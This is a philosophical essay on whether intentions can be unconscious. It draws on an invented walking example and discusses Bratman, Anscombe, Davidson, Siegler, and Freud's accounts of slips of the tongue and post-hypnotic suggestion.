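# Must an intention be conscious? Unconscious intentions, self-report and memory

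## What is an intention, and how could one be unconscious?

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something. It guides what a person does and limits what else she can sensibly plan. Someone who intends to catch the 8.15 train has stopped considering whether to catch it, sets an alarm, and turns down an 8.30 breakfast. People usually know what they intend, and the ordinary way to find out is to ask them. An unconscious intention would be one the person is not aware of having. The idea is familiar from psychoanalysis and from everyday accusations ("you meant to miss that flight"), but philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense, and psychologists disagree about whether anyone has found an example. They disagree partly because "not aware" can mean several things, and a claim that is obviously true in one sense may be doubtful in another.

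In an invented example, Marta walks home from work most evenings past the house of Ines, a friend she fell out with two years ago. This route takes ten minutes longer than the direct one. When roadworks close the street, she finds another way round that still passes the house. In the weeks when Ines is abroad, Marta goes straight home. Anyone who watched her for a few months would say that she means to pass the house. Versions of this example can differ in what Marta herself could say about it.

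She may be thinking about dinner as she walks, not Ines, but if a colleague asked why she goes that way, she would answer at once that she wants to see whether Ines is in. "Unconscious" here means only that she is not attending to her aim. In that sense, almost all of a person's intentions are unconscious almost all the time.

Suppose instead that when the colleague asks, Marta honestly answers that she doesn't know, she just goes that way. Thinking harder doesn't help. Here "unconscious" means that she can't bring the intention to mind, which is a stronger claim than that she wasn't attending to it.

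Or she answers readily but wrongly. She says she walks that way for the exercise, and she believes it. But she never takes the longer, hillier loop through the park, and exercise does not explain why she goes straight home when Ines is away. In this version she not only lacks a true belief about her aim but has a false one, and she would deny the real aim if someone suggested it.

Finally, suppose that in March she told her sister she was going to walk past the house every evening until Ines came out and spoke to her. By October she has forgotten the conversation and the decision, but she still walks that way. Her intention in March was conscious by any standard. She has since lost the memory of it, but that doesn't settle whether the intention itself has lasted, whether a new one has replaced it, or whether only a habit is left.

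If any of these are cases of intending without awareness, other people can explain what Marta does by an aim she would not recognise, and may hold her responsible for it. The answer also matters for machines, because a system that reports unreliably on itself might fail to report a goal it has or report one it lacks.

### What intentions do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three things that the word "intention" covers. Marta intends to pass the house tomorrow; she turns left at the chemist's with the intention of passing it; and she passes it intentionally. Philosophers disagree about which of these should be used to explain the others. Donald Davidson at first thought that "with the intention of" redescribes an action in terms of a desire and a belief, so he needed no separate state of intending. He changed his mind because of what he called pure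 intending, which is intending to do something without having taken any step towards it. A person can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action yet to redescribe. Most philosophers since have treated intention as a distinct state of mind. A minority, who follow Elizabeth Anscombe, hold that to intend something is to be already on the way to doing it, however little one has done so far. They need to explain the case of a man who means to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He still intends to take the shortest route, but it is odd to say that he is on the way to doing so.

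Michael Bratman gives the most developed account of what an intention does. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he starts by asking why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and there is often too little of it when the moment comes. The other is that people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. An intention helps because it settles a question in advance, so the agent and others can base further plans on the answer.

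It could not do that if people kept reopening the question, so the second feature of intentions is resistance to reconsideration. In one of Bratman's examples, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. He might reasonably pick the concert if he worked through the whole choice again, but that would take time and effort, and he may already have fitted other plans around the theatre. So it can be reasonable for him to go in without reconsidering. But if he came to believe that he could not get in at all, he would have to think again, because nobody can rationally intend what he believes he cannot do.

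Intentions also prompt reasoning about means and limit which means are considered. Bratman intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can rule out the afternoon limousine before comparing any prices. That leaves a taxi and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. When the time comes, the finished plan normally controls what he does. Marta seems to do the same kind of thing when she detours round the roadworks, keeping her end fixed while she looks for new means.

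Bratman thinks people usually rely on habits, and on psychological mechanisms that pick out what is salient and detect problems, rather than deliberating about whether to reconsider an intention. So even in a theory built around planning, some of what an intention does happens without explicit thought, though this leaves open whether all of it could.

### Desires, wishes, motives, habits and reflexes

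Marta may want to see Ines and also want never to think about her again, without being irrational. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and wants to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both. If he *intended* to do both, he would be open to criticism. Intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, because they are parts of plans. *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman 2017) later grounds this demand partly in self-governance, as well as in the practical benefits of planning.

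A wish requires even less than a desire. Marta can wish that the quarrel had never happened, but she cannot intend it. A motive is whatever draws her towards the aim, perhaps guilt or curiosity. The same guilt might have led her to write a letter instead, so identifying someone's motive is not enough to identify her intention.

Habit is the hardest thing to distinguish from intention. Repetition builds a habit, and a familiar cue sets it off. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once he is on his bicycle and in "automatic pilot", he may well ride straight past. His habit conflicts with his intention. If Marta's route were pure habit, she would presumably take it even when Ines was abroad. A reflex, such as a blink at a puff of air, involves no plan and does not adapt its means to an end.

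A subtler confusion is between doing something intentionally and intending to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man whose job is to pump a household's water and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. On one view, he poisons the household intentionally, although he never intended or wanted to harm anyone in it. Similarly, Marta might really walk for exercise, know that her route passes the house, and not care. She might then pass the house intentionally without that being her aim.

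Bratman argues that someone can do something intentionally without intending to do it, even when they are trying to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and that there is a reward for hitting either. He hits target 1 by skill and in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. Suppose that doing something intentionally always requires intending to do it. Then he intended to hit target 1, and since he was trying equally hard to hit target 2, he intended to hit that too. But he knows he can't hit both, so these intentions would conflict with his beliefs and make him irrational. He isn't irrational, because trying for both is a sensible strategy. Bratman concludes that the player intended to hit neither target, and perhaps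 intended only to try for each.

Hugh McCann objects that this adds states that are very like intentions but not quite intentions. One could say instead that the player intends both, and that the requirement of consistency can be set aside when there is good reason. But if Bratman is right, evidence that behaviour aims at a goal is not enough to show that the agent has settled on it, whether the aim is conscious or unconscious.

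### Distal and proximal, standing and occurrent

Alfred Mele calls an intention to do something later a distal intention, and an intention to do something now a proximal intention. In *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, Pacherie (2006) lists several rival pairs of names for roughly the same division, including John Searle's prior intentions and intentions in action, and Bratman's future-directed and present-directed intentions. She also sorts the functions that philosophers have attributed to intentions into two groups. Before the action, an intention ends deliberation about what to do, prompts planning, and supports coordination. When it is time to act, an intention starts the action, keeps it going, guides it, and monitors progress so that the agent can correct mistakes.

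An intention to act later differs from a proximal intention, which is an intention to act now, in more than timing. When Pacherie decides on Monday to visit the hairdresser later in the week, she need not know where she will be when she sets out. On the day, she has to think about *this* bus, *that* stop, *this* door. Below proximal intentions, Pacherie's scheme has motor intentions, which govern the fine detail of movement. Proximal intentions work at the speed of conscious perception and thought, and motor intentions largely work faster. It may therefore be quite plausible that an intention governing the angle of a wrist is unconscious, but much less plausible that an intention to emigrate is.

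Another distinction is between standing states and occurrent events. Marta still intends to walk past the house while she is asleep, just as she still believes that Paris is in France. In *Against Unconscious Volition*, Bayne (2024) groups intentions with beliefs and desires as states that can persist while the mind is idle. He contrasts them with volitions, his word for the events that start and guide an action. A reviewer of Mele's book *Effective Intentions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that a distal intention need not come to mind when the time to act arrives. Thinking about what one is about to do is also not enough for intending it. A driver may foresee that she is about to hit another car without intending to.

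A state is personal if it belongs to the person, and subpersonal if it belongs to some part of her. In Bayne's example, someone's decision to walk along a beach is personal, while the computations that steer her between the boulders are subpersonal. Nobody is puzzled that those computations are unconscious, so an unconscious intention is interesting only if it is Marta's own, and not just a process inside her that moves her past a house.

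### Four ways to be conscious

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished two ideas that people tend to confuse. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with a toothache. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action. Block's word for "available" is "poised", which Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads as a particular kind of disposition. The content need not be in use, but it must be ready for use in the right manner. It is not obvious whether this covers Marta's intention at noon, which would shape her evening plans if the subject arose while she was busy with a spreadsheet. Someone could count that as access or require something more immediate.

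Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, stresses that Block's distinction between the two ideas is mainly conceptual, and that it is a further claim that one ever occurs without the other. Block's examples of this include very brief visual memories, which he thinks people experience without having full access to them.

An intention is reportable if the agent can state the aim when asked. This is narrower than access. Block includes control of speech in access, but treating it separately helps because an agent might use an aim in planning and be unable to put it into words. Self-attribution, which differs from both, is the agent's belief that she has the intention. That belief is about her own mind, whereas the intention is about a house and a route.

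| What is missing | What can remain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal consciousness | Access (on a generous reading), report, self-attribution | At noon Marta feels nothing about tonight's walk, but keeps the evening free for it and would say so |
| Access | Phenomenal consciousness, if Block is right | A faint pull towards the corner, gone before she can use it or mention it |
| Reportability | Phenomenal consciousness, use in planning, self-attribution | A stroke takes away her language, and she still knows where she means to go |
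| Self-attribution | Phenomenal consciousness, access, report of the aim | A small child says "going to Granny's" and fetches her shoes, with no thought about her own mind |

Self-attribution can also occur almost alone. Take the Marta who could not explain her route, and suppose a friend shows her a map of her walks with the dates of Ines's holidays marked on it. The map persuades her that she has been trying to see Ines, and she can now say so, but she believes it much as she would believe a doctor's diagnosis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers think that people have some way of knowing their own minds that no one else can use. This is traditionally called introspection. (Anscombe called an agent's special knowledge of her own actions practical knowledge.) Marta did not learn of her intention in any such way. She relied on the same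 evidence as her friend, who reached the conclusion first.

Two proposals about belief try to capture what she is missing. David Finkelstein counts a belief as conscious if the person can express it simply by ascribing it to herself. *Finkelstein on the Distinction between Conscious and Unconscious Belief* (2010) offers a replacement, on which a belief is conscious if the person has actually ascribed it to herself without relying on evidence about her behaviour. Applied to intentions, both proposals leave Marta's aim unconscious even after the map has convinced her, since she is inferring it from where she walks. The proposals disagree about the version of Marta who is thinking about dinner and would answer if asked. For Finkelstein her aim is already conscious, because she has the ability he requires, but on the replacement it is unconscious until she tells someone, or tells herself.

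## Must someone who intends something know it?

Suppose a neighbour stops Marta in the street and asks why she is always walking past Ines's house. If she answers "to see whether Ines is in", she has explained herself, and she didn't have to check anything first. If she answers "Am I? I had no idea she lived here", the question has nowhere to go. Whatever Marta was doing intentionally, passing Ines's house was not it. Small exchanges like this one lie behind an argument that unconscious intentions are impossible:

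1. Anyone who is doing something intentionally knows what she is doing and why, and knows it without observing herself.
2. Knowledge of this kind is conscious.
3. So nobody acts with an intention that she is not conscious of.

This argument covers only intentions that someone is already acting on. But people who believe in unconscious intentions want to explain behaviour with them, and they couldn't if an intention had to become conscious as soon as someone acted on it. If the argument is sound, the Marta who says she walks that way for the exercise does not intend to see Ines. She may wish to see her, and the wish may influence where she walks, but it isn't an intention. No experiment could show otherwise, because any aim a psychologist found outside awareness would, by definition, not be an intention.

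### Where the knowledge comes in

Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire each defended the first premise in the 1950s. In her book *Intention*, Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She admits that this sense is hard to define without circularity. Someone who knocks a cup off a table can answer "Why?" with "because I was startled", but this does not give a reason for acting.

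Anscombe looks at answers that reject the question "Why?" The relevant one here is "I did not know I was doing that." The answer "No particular reason" does not reject the question, since someone doodling in a meeting may have no particular reason for it and still be doodling intentionally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument that ignorance rules the question out as follows. A person who acts for a reason knows an explanation of what she is doing that cites her reason, and she can't know why she is doing something without knowing that she is doing it. On this picture, such knowledge separates acting for a reason from the merely purposive behaviour of other animals. A cat stalking a bird adjusts its movements to an end, but nobody supposes that it could tell itself why. So the dispute about Marta is partly about whether, on her evening walks, she is more like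 the neighbour who can answer or more like the cat.

Hampshire held that a man who does something without knowing that he is doing it cannot be doing it intentionally (quoted in Vekony, Mele and Rose, *Intentional Action Without Knowledge*). He also thought that intention was the one concept to keep "free from any taint of the less than conscious" (quoted in Burwood's 1981 doctoral thesis on unconscious motives, *Reason, Motivation and Behaviour*).

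Anscombe uses "without observation" to exclude inference as well as looking. Marta still has to watch for the kerb and the street sign to get home, but Anscombe claims that Marta's knowledge of what she is doing goes beyond anything that watching herself could support. Anscombe adds that when someone fails to do what she intends, and the failure doesn't come from a false belief about how to do it, the mistake is in the performance and not in the judgement. If Marta means to turn left at the chemist's and absently turns right, her mistake is in the turning, whereas an observer who had predicted a left turn would have made a mistake in judgement.

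People always do many things they don't know about, so the premise would be plainly false without a qualification. Vekony and colleagues use the example of Don, who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and unwittingly alerts a prowler. Some philosophers, following Donald Davidson, say that Don performed one action with four descriptions, while others count at least four actions. On Davidson's view, whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described. Don's action was intentional under the description "flipping the switch" but not under "alerting a prowler". The premise therefore has to be that a person knows what she is doing under each description under which she does it intentionally.

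This makes the argument harder to refute than it looks. Marta knows that she is walking home, and she probably knows that she is passing the house. In the version where she talks about exercise, she doesn't know that she is checking on Ines. Her friend with the map has picked a description that Marta would reject, and the question is whether her walk could still be intentional under that description.

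### Ten carbon copies and a numb fist

Davidson himself thought the first premise was false. Before photocopiers, people made copies by putting sheets of inked carbon paper between the pages, so that the pressure of the pen went through the stack. Davidson imagines a man who is trying to make ten copies at once. The man knows only that he is trying, since he can't tell as he writes whether the bottom sheets are taking the ink. He may therefore be making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is.

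Kieran Setiya gives the example of a man who is recovering from paralysis and isn't sure whether he can clench his fist yet. With his hand behind his back and numbed by anaesthetic, so that he can neither see nor feel it, he tries, and the fist closes. It seems that he clenched it intentionally and that clenching it was exactly what he intended, though he may not have believed that he was doing it.

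Philosophers who want to keep the link between intention and knowledge have three ways of handling such cases. Gilbert Harman and David Velleman hold that the patient intends only to *try* to clench his fist, which he does know he is doing. But if the fist stays open, this account implies that he has done everything he intended, since he tried, and he would surely say that he hadn't. The reply also doesn't help with someone who intends to post the bills on the way to work but knows that he is forgetful, because he may doubt that he will even try.

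Another reply is that belief comes in degrees. Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident that he is doing something or will do it. The patient is unsure that his fist is closing, but he is surer than he would be if he hadn't decided to close it. One could also say that the will is a capacity to know what one is doing, and that something (here the anaesthetic) can interfere with it and leave only a partial belief. This sounds right about the fist, but it is a large concession, because it allows someone to act intentionally without knowing it when something blocks the knowledge. A believer in unconscious intentions could then say that something in Marta's mind blocks hers.

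Michael Thompson and others question the examples. "She is crossing the road" can be true of a woman even if a car hits her as she steps off the kerb, because to be doing something is only to be on the way to having done it. So perhaps the man with the carbon paper *does* know that he is making ten copies, even if he doesn't know whether they are coming out. He would know what is in progress without needing to know how it will end. This reply works less well for the man with the bills, who hasn't started. It also risks making the knowledge too easy to have. Anscombe warned against the "false avenue of escape" of saying that a person really is doing, in the intentional sense, whatever she thinks she is doing.

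None of the three is clearly successful, and the safest conclusion is that the first premise is too strong as it stands. But the examples give only limited support to unconscious intentions. The man with the carbon paper could immediately say why he is pressing so hard, the patient knows what he is trying to do with his hand, and the forgetful man knows what he intends about the bills. They just don't know whether they are succeeding or will succeed. So the defender of the argument can fall back on a weaker premise, that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows what she is *trying* to do. This premise is consistent with all three cases and still rules out Marta's aim, because she doesn't know that she is trying to see Ines.

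The same goes for much of the evidence about ordinary usage. Vekony and colleagues asked 250 American adults about cases of skilled action. In one, Andy, who makes 92 per cent of his basketball free throws, shoots just as lightning cuts the power, and he can't see or hear the ball go in. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), participants across five such stories gave an average of 5.06 to the statement that the agent did it intentionally, 2.38 to the statement that he knew he was doing it, and 2.20 to the statement that he was aware of doing it. (In a golf version the rating for "intentionally" was only 4.40, not reliably above the midpoint.) This is decent evidence that most people don't share Hampshire's view. But Andy, like the carbon copier, knows what he is trying to do and doesn't know whether he has done it.

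The researchers' other study, again with 250 people, comes closer. In one of its five stories, Suzy locks her front door while thinking about her day, is unaware of doing so, and has to go back and check. The averages across the five stories were 4.88 for "intentionally", 3.32 for "knew" and 3.05 for "aware". Participants were evidently less convinced that these agents didn't know. Among those who clearly denied both knowledge and awareness, the average for "intentionally" fell to 4.38, slightly above the midpoint. And Suzy would readily say that she means to lock her door when she leaves for work. She was unaware of the act, which is different from having an aim she couldn't have acknowledged. The researchers don't claim that a survey can settle whether the premise is true, but they think its defenders should explain why ordinary speakers disagree with them, which seems fair.

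### Grice's objection

Paul Grice questions where the knowledge could come from. Suppose that deciding to go to the dentist tomorrow involves coming to believe that you will go. You didn't have sufficient evidence for this belief before you decided, and you didn't decide by weighing evidence about your future movements. You believe it because you have settled on doing it. In any other case we would criticise someone who formed a belief in that way, and Grice says that this account would make decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking".

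On Grice's account, people know what they have decided and roughly what they can do, and they infer from this what they are doing or going to do. The inference is so quick and reliable that it can look like a special form of knowledge.

Several philosophers have tried to show that the belief that you will do what you intend can be justified. Harman and Velleman argue that you may form a belief without prior evidence if you know that the evidence will be there once you have formed it. If your decisions to go to the dentist generally get you there, then deciding to go supplies the evidence that you will. Critics reply with the case of a man at the edge of a chasm who has no evidence that he can jump it but knows that he would succeed if he believed he would. His belief would turn out true, but forming it still looks like an act of faith. Setiya proposes that intentions don't need the usual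 evidence when the agent knows how to do the thing intended. Most of us know how to walk to the dentist but not how to leap a chasm.

A general ban on beliefs without prior evidence would rule out some of the knowledge we have of our own minds. I can know that I believe Paris is in France without observing my behaviour or inferring it from anything. The open question is whether someone can also have this kind of knowledge about things outside the mind, such as what they are doing in the street.

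Grice may well be right, but his objection doesn't make room for unconscious intentions either. His inference starts from the agent's knowledge of her own will. If Marta lacks that knowledge, she has nothing to infer from, and it remains an open question whether she can intend something without knowing it. An opponent could restate the argument as a claim about knowing what one intends. But if knowing one's own will is distinct from willing, it is unclear why a person could never will something without knowing it.

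### Could the knowledge be tacit?

Someone can accept that intentional action involves knowledge but deny that the knowledge must be conscious. In setting out Anscombe's view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the knowledge "need not involve conscious belief".

In one sense this is obviously right, since Marta knows where she is going and why even while she is thinking about dinner. A sensible version of the second premise requires only that an agent be able to bring her aim to mind. The philosopher Peter Alexander, whose view Burwood discusses, holds this about reasons. On his view, I can act for a reason without attending to it or being able to state it, but I must be able to become aware of it by thinking about what I am doing, and to recognise it as mine.

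Burwood thinks that even this asks too much. He imagines a woman at a party who tells a boastful pianist that she had thought only a novice would find that piece difficult. She says it because she likes deflating braggarts and he has been boasting all evening. She also believes that he plays badly, that boasting ruins parties, and that a pianist is someone who plays the piano, which she might have to explain to a foreigner or a child. Burwood can find no principled place to stop the list. He infers that nobody could give all of their reasons for anything, so awareness can't be a condition of having a reason. But someone who can't list every reason may still recognise each one when it is mentioned. The woman would accept every item on the list, whereas the Marta who talks about exercise would reject the reason suggested to her. The example shows that reasons can be tacit, but it does little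 to undermine Alexander's condition.

Whether Marta knows what she is doing, in a way that she can't bring to mind, depends on what counts as knowing. Her detours suggest that something in her is keeping track of whether the walk serves its purpose. If that is enough for knowing, then she knows, but so does the cat, and Anscombe's premise no longer separates acting for a reason from stalking a bird. The premise is then easy to accept and doesn't threaten unconscious intentions. If knowing requires being able to answer the neighbour, the premise does exclude Marta's aim, but only by assuming what her friend with the map would deny.

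There may be an intermediate case. Suppose Marta also turns down lifts home from a colleague and avoids evening classes that would keep her late, each time giving an excuse she believes. Her aim is shaping her plans as intentions do, which is much more than a cat can manage. The aim would also be less unconscious, because an aim that can enter into planning is available for at least some reasoning, even if she can't report it. I don't think the concept of knowledge settles whether this is an intention. That depends on how much of this a mind can do without the person being able to find out by asking herself, which is an empirical question.

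### Siegler and his critics

A short series of papers addressed the argument most directly, beginning in 1967 with Frederick Siegler's "Unconscious Intentions" in the journal *Inquiry*. Siegler argued against Freud that the notion of an unconscious intention is incoherent. Burwood describes his case in detail. According to Siegler, a person can't be mistaken about what she intends, so if she sincerely says that she intends something, she does. To intend something is also to acknowledge to oneself that one intends it. The person also wants some state of affairs that doesn't yet exist, has other desires connected with it, and often does, or tries to do, what she says she intends. Siegler held that talk of unconscious intentions doesn't fit this pattern. He accepted unconscious wishes and desires, which can overcome people and make them ashamed, and he thought that slips of the tongue revealed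 them.

Burwood points out that most of this list doesn't help settle the question, because unconscious intentions, if there were any, would also involve wanting something that isn't yet so and would have related desires around them. The argument depends on the claims that nobody can be wrong about her intentions and that everybody acknowledges them, which the other side denies. A patient might say after a year of analysis, "I see now that I was trying to make him leave." People who believe in unconscious intentions think she is describing an intention she had and didn't know about. Siegler has to interpret her remark differently, since on his view she can't have had such an intention. Burwood concludes that each side assumes its answer, and that Hampshire was wise to say only how the concept *ought* to be kept.

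Burwood also finds a tension within Siegler's list. If a sincere statement of intention is always true, then someone could intend things all her life and never do any of them. But Siegler says that if a person never did what she claimed to intend, we would hesitate to say that she intended it. Burwood's example is someone who has been "intending" for years to write a certain letter, with nothing to stop her. At some point we say that she only hoped to write it. He thinks philosophers must choose whether a person's word or her behaviour finally settles what she intends.

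That seems too strict to me, as more than one kind of evidence can bear on whether a concept applies. But the letter example weakens Siegler's position, because if behaviour can overrule a sincere "I intend to", it is no longer obvious that it could never overrule a sincere "I don't". It is easier to show that an intention is missing, from years of unwritten letters, than to show that one is present, because the same walk past the same house might come from a wish or a habit. But this only makes it hard to show that someone has an intention they sincerely deny, whereas Siegler claimed that they could not have one.

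Shope (1970), in *Freud on conscious and unconscious intentions*, replied in the same journal. Hamlyn (1971), in *Unconscious Intentions*, asks whether one can do something intentionally without being conscious of doing it, and observes that many philosophers would say no, on the grounds that knowing what we are doing is essential to intention. He defends unconscious intentions without relying on Freud's theory. Gustafson (1973), in *On Unconscious Intentions*, explains that if this defence worked, arguments like Siegler's would fail to show that the Freudian notion is incoherent, and ordinary, non-psychoanalytic cases would provide grounds for rebuilding it.

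Ordinary cases seem the right place to look for unconscious intentions. If the idea of an unconscious intention is incoherent, there can't be a single example, so one good example is enough to defeat the charge. An example that people accept before they have heard of repression also doesn't depend on Freud's theory. If a friend tells you after dinner that you kept steering the conversation round to your promotion, you might wince and say "I suppose I was." You would seem to be admitting to an intention you hadn't noticed. Siegler could reply that you have discovered a *wish* to talk about the promotion, which would bring back Burwood's impasse. But that reply is harder to defend here than in psychoanalysis, because you found the openings and took them one after another, and a wish alone doesn't explain that.

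In a London thesis, *Unconscious intentions*, Steele (1974) examined three then-recent writings on the subject at length and then argued, more speculatively, that there is no good reason to suppose that unconscious intentions exist. This is a different sort of claim from Siegler's, and I think a better one to argue about. *Defense, dreams and rationality* (1983) described philosophers as still often calling the idea contradictory while shedding little light on the puzzles around it.

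Burwood concludes from the stalemate that unconscious intentions are possible and that Freud's work gives us every reason to believe in them. The stalemate doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If nobody can prove that a notion is incoherent, it may be coherent, or the proof may be hard to find.

The argument does show that something is lost when a person can't know her own aim. Marta can't tell her sister that she'll be late because she is going to look in on Ines, so the aim can't help her coordinate with other people in the way Bratman describes. Nor can she reconsider it by asking herself whether two years is long enough. Someone who thinks these things are essential will refuse to call it an intention, and the cases of the carbon copies and the numb fist don't prove her wrong. But the aim could still persist from week to week, lead Marta round roadworks and rule out the evening class.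 If something in Marta does all that, the remaining disagreement is over how many of an intention's functions a state must perform before it can explain a person's actions as an intention does.

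## Do unconscious intentions explain actions as conscious reasons do?

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, thought that much of what people do makes sense only if they have aims they know nothing about. In *Psychopathology of Everyday Life*, Freud (1901) discusses a slip of the tongue reported by Rudolf Meringer, a philologist who collected speech errors. The President of the Austrian House of Deputies rose to open a session and declared it closed. He noticed only when people laughed, and then corrected himself. Meringer suspected that the President expected little good from the session and wished he could close it.

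When Freud used the example later in his lectures, he said that the slip showed an intention to close the session, and that we need only take the President at his word. Freud agreed that the President also meant to open the session, and held that one intention interfered with the other. This was his answer to the obvious objection that the President knows best what he meant, and that he meant to open it.

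Another of Freud's examples comes from hypnosis. A doctor orders a hypnotised patient to do something at a set time after waking. In a version by the French doctor Hippolyte Bernheim, the patient was to open an umbrella in the ward five minutes after he woke. When the time came, he opened it with no memory of the order and no idea why he was doing it. In *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis* (1912), Freud reasons that the order must have been active in the patient's mind, because it led him to act. But the patient was aware only of the idea of the act, so the order was "active and unconscious at the same time".

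Freud also describes a woman who kept washing her hands and would touch door handles only with her elbow. She had been unfaithful to her husband and had tried to put the memory out of her mind. Freud compared her to Lady Macbeth and took the washing as an attempt to recover her lost innocence.

In each case Freud starts from behaviour that doesn't fit any aim the person acknowledges. He finds an aim that it would fit, and concludes that the person is unknowingly acting on it. People often reason about one another in this way. If someone keeps leaving the same colleague off group emails, seemingly by accident, the rest of the office will conclude that this person unconsciously wants to exclude the colleague. They may well be right, but that depends on how closely the behaviour fits the supposed aim, and on whether something simpler would explain it equally well.

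Freud points to gaps in a person's conscious thoughts and says that only unconscious thoughts could fill them. Wakefield (2018), in *Freud and Philosophy of Mind*, thinks this argument can't stand alone. Most philosophers and psychologists in Freud's day held that all mental states are conscious, and they could reply that only brain activity fills the gaps. So Freud first needs an account of what makes a state mental. On Wakefield's reconstruction, Freud holds that a state is mental because it represents something, whether or not the person is conscious of it.

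Even if this is right, it doesn't show that Freud's unconscious states include intentions, because fears, memories and wishes also represent things. When the hypnotised patient opens the umbrella, he is aware of his intention but doesn't know where it came from. A better candidate for an unconscious intention is whatever he had during the five minutes before, when he might have been chatting to a nurse. That would be a distal intention, and he couldn't have brought it to mind however hard he thought. But good timing alone doesn't show that he intended anything, since an alarm clock also goes off at the right moment.

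Modern psychology does not settle the matter in Freud's favour either. Some people think it vindicates him because cognitive psychologists describe a great deal of mental processing that nobody is aware of. *Are there unconscious mental processes?* distinguishes this "cognitive unconscious" from Freud's distinctive idea of an unconscious made up of impulses pressing for expression and defences that hold them back. Someone could accept that reading a sentence involves a great deal of unconscious processing and still doubt that the President was trying to close the session.

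### Intention or discharge?

It isn't clear that Freud meant intentions in the ordinary sense. He told his audience that the "meaning" of a slip is the intention it serves and its place in a sequence of mental events, and that in most of his examples one could replace "meaning" with either "intention" or "tendency". But a tendency is much weaker than an intention, since even a car with worn steering has a tendency to pull to the left.

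In the 1980 thesis *Unconscious intentions in Freud's theory of mind*, O'Reilly argues that Freud did think people intend their slips unconsciously. O'Reilly is arguing against Gregory Boudreaux, who reads Freud as saying that a slip is an automatic discharge of a repressed wish. Boudreaux accepts that a slip has what philosophers call intentionality, but this means only that it is about something. A fear of dogs is about dogs, but nobody has to intend it. So the President's "closed" could express a wish about the session and still be no more intended than dropping a cup when startled.

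O'Reilly replies that a speaker can unconsciously intend a slip without planning it beforehand. It is enough that the slip comes from purposeful mental processes that the speaker could in principle become aware of. He also thinks any sound definition of intended action must allow for slips, because they resemble actions that come from unconscious desires, and we already count those actions as intended.

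This last step is unlikely to persuade Boudreaux, who could say about the other actions what he says about slips. A desire can produce behaviour without the person doing anything *in order to* satisfy it. A hungry man's mouth waters at the smell of bread, but he doesn't salivate in order to get lunch. O'Reilly may be right about what Freud believed, since Freud repeatedly speaks of purposes. Whether Freud had grounds for believing it is a separate question, and his examples differ a good deal in what they support.

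In some slips of the tongue, the speaker knew about the interfering thought before he spoke. One man, describing some shady dealings, said that certain facts were then "refilled". When asked about it, he explained that he had wanted to call the business filthy, had thought better of it, and had tried to say "revealed". The conscious intention he had dropped still affected what he said. In other cases, the speaker recognises the thought as his own but is surprised that it was at work. Finally, a man proposing a toast called on the company to hiccough to the health of their chief. (The German words for hiccoughing and clinking glasses differ by a prefix.) Freud thinks the man wanted to mock his chief and would angrily deny it.

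Freud explains all of these as thoughts that the speaker has held back, more or less thoroughly, and that have come out another way. But only his explanation of the toast requires an intention that the speaker can't find in himself, and that explanation has the least evidence. Freud never questioned this man but imagined the interview, including the angry denial. The President may have known that he was dreading the session, in which case his wish was not unconscious.

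### Slips without a motive

Meringer, who explained the President's slip by a wish, also offered a more ordinary explanation. He had observed that people very often swap a word for its opposite, because the two are so closely associated in their minds that it is easy to call up the wrong one. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt generalised the idea. On his account, spoken sounds and words constantly call up others, and an unwanted one gets into speech when the attention that normally keeps it out relaxes.

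Freud called Wundt's observations "absolutely justified", but he said that in nearly all the slips he had collected he could also find a disturbing influence from outside the intended sentence. He compared the ordinary explanations to telling the police that loneliness and darkness had stolen one's watch. Darkness makes a robbery easier, but someone still has to take the watch. Similarly, a tired speaker with two similar words in mind can easily slip, but Freud wanted to know why he does, since people use words that resemble other words all day and usually get them right.

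The same objection applies to Freud's own explanation. People often open meetings they would rather not attend, and hardly any of them declare the meeting closed. If the association between two words isn't enough to explain a slip because it so often causes no slip, neither is the wish. The comparison with the robbery also assumes what Freud has to prove, that a slip of the tongue needs an agent as a theft does. It could instead be like slipping on an icy road, which can happen without anyone pushing.

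Replying to his critics in New Left Review, the Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro says that what Freud treated as merely "favourable circumstances" are the real and sufficient causes of the great majority of slips. He thinks Freud underestimated them partly because he had learned about them from Meringer and his co-author, who put most slips down to interference between neighbouring sounds. Timpanaro gives more weight to what he calls banalisation, the tendency to replace an unusual word or construction with a familiar one. Scholars who compare old manuscripts know that copyists tend to do this, and Timpanaro thinks speakers do too.

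Timpanaro's main example is a young man who was quoting a line of Virgil to Freud and left out the word *aliquis*, "someone". Freud asked him to say whatever came into his head, and his associations led to his fear that a woman was pregnant. Timpanaro points out that the word is awkward for a German speaker and that the line makes sense without it. He also argues that the young man could have reached the same worry from any other word in the line. The association between opposites helps explain the President's slip, but banalisation doesn't, since "closed" is no more familiar than "open".

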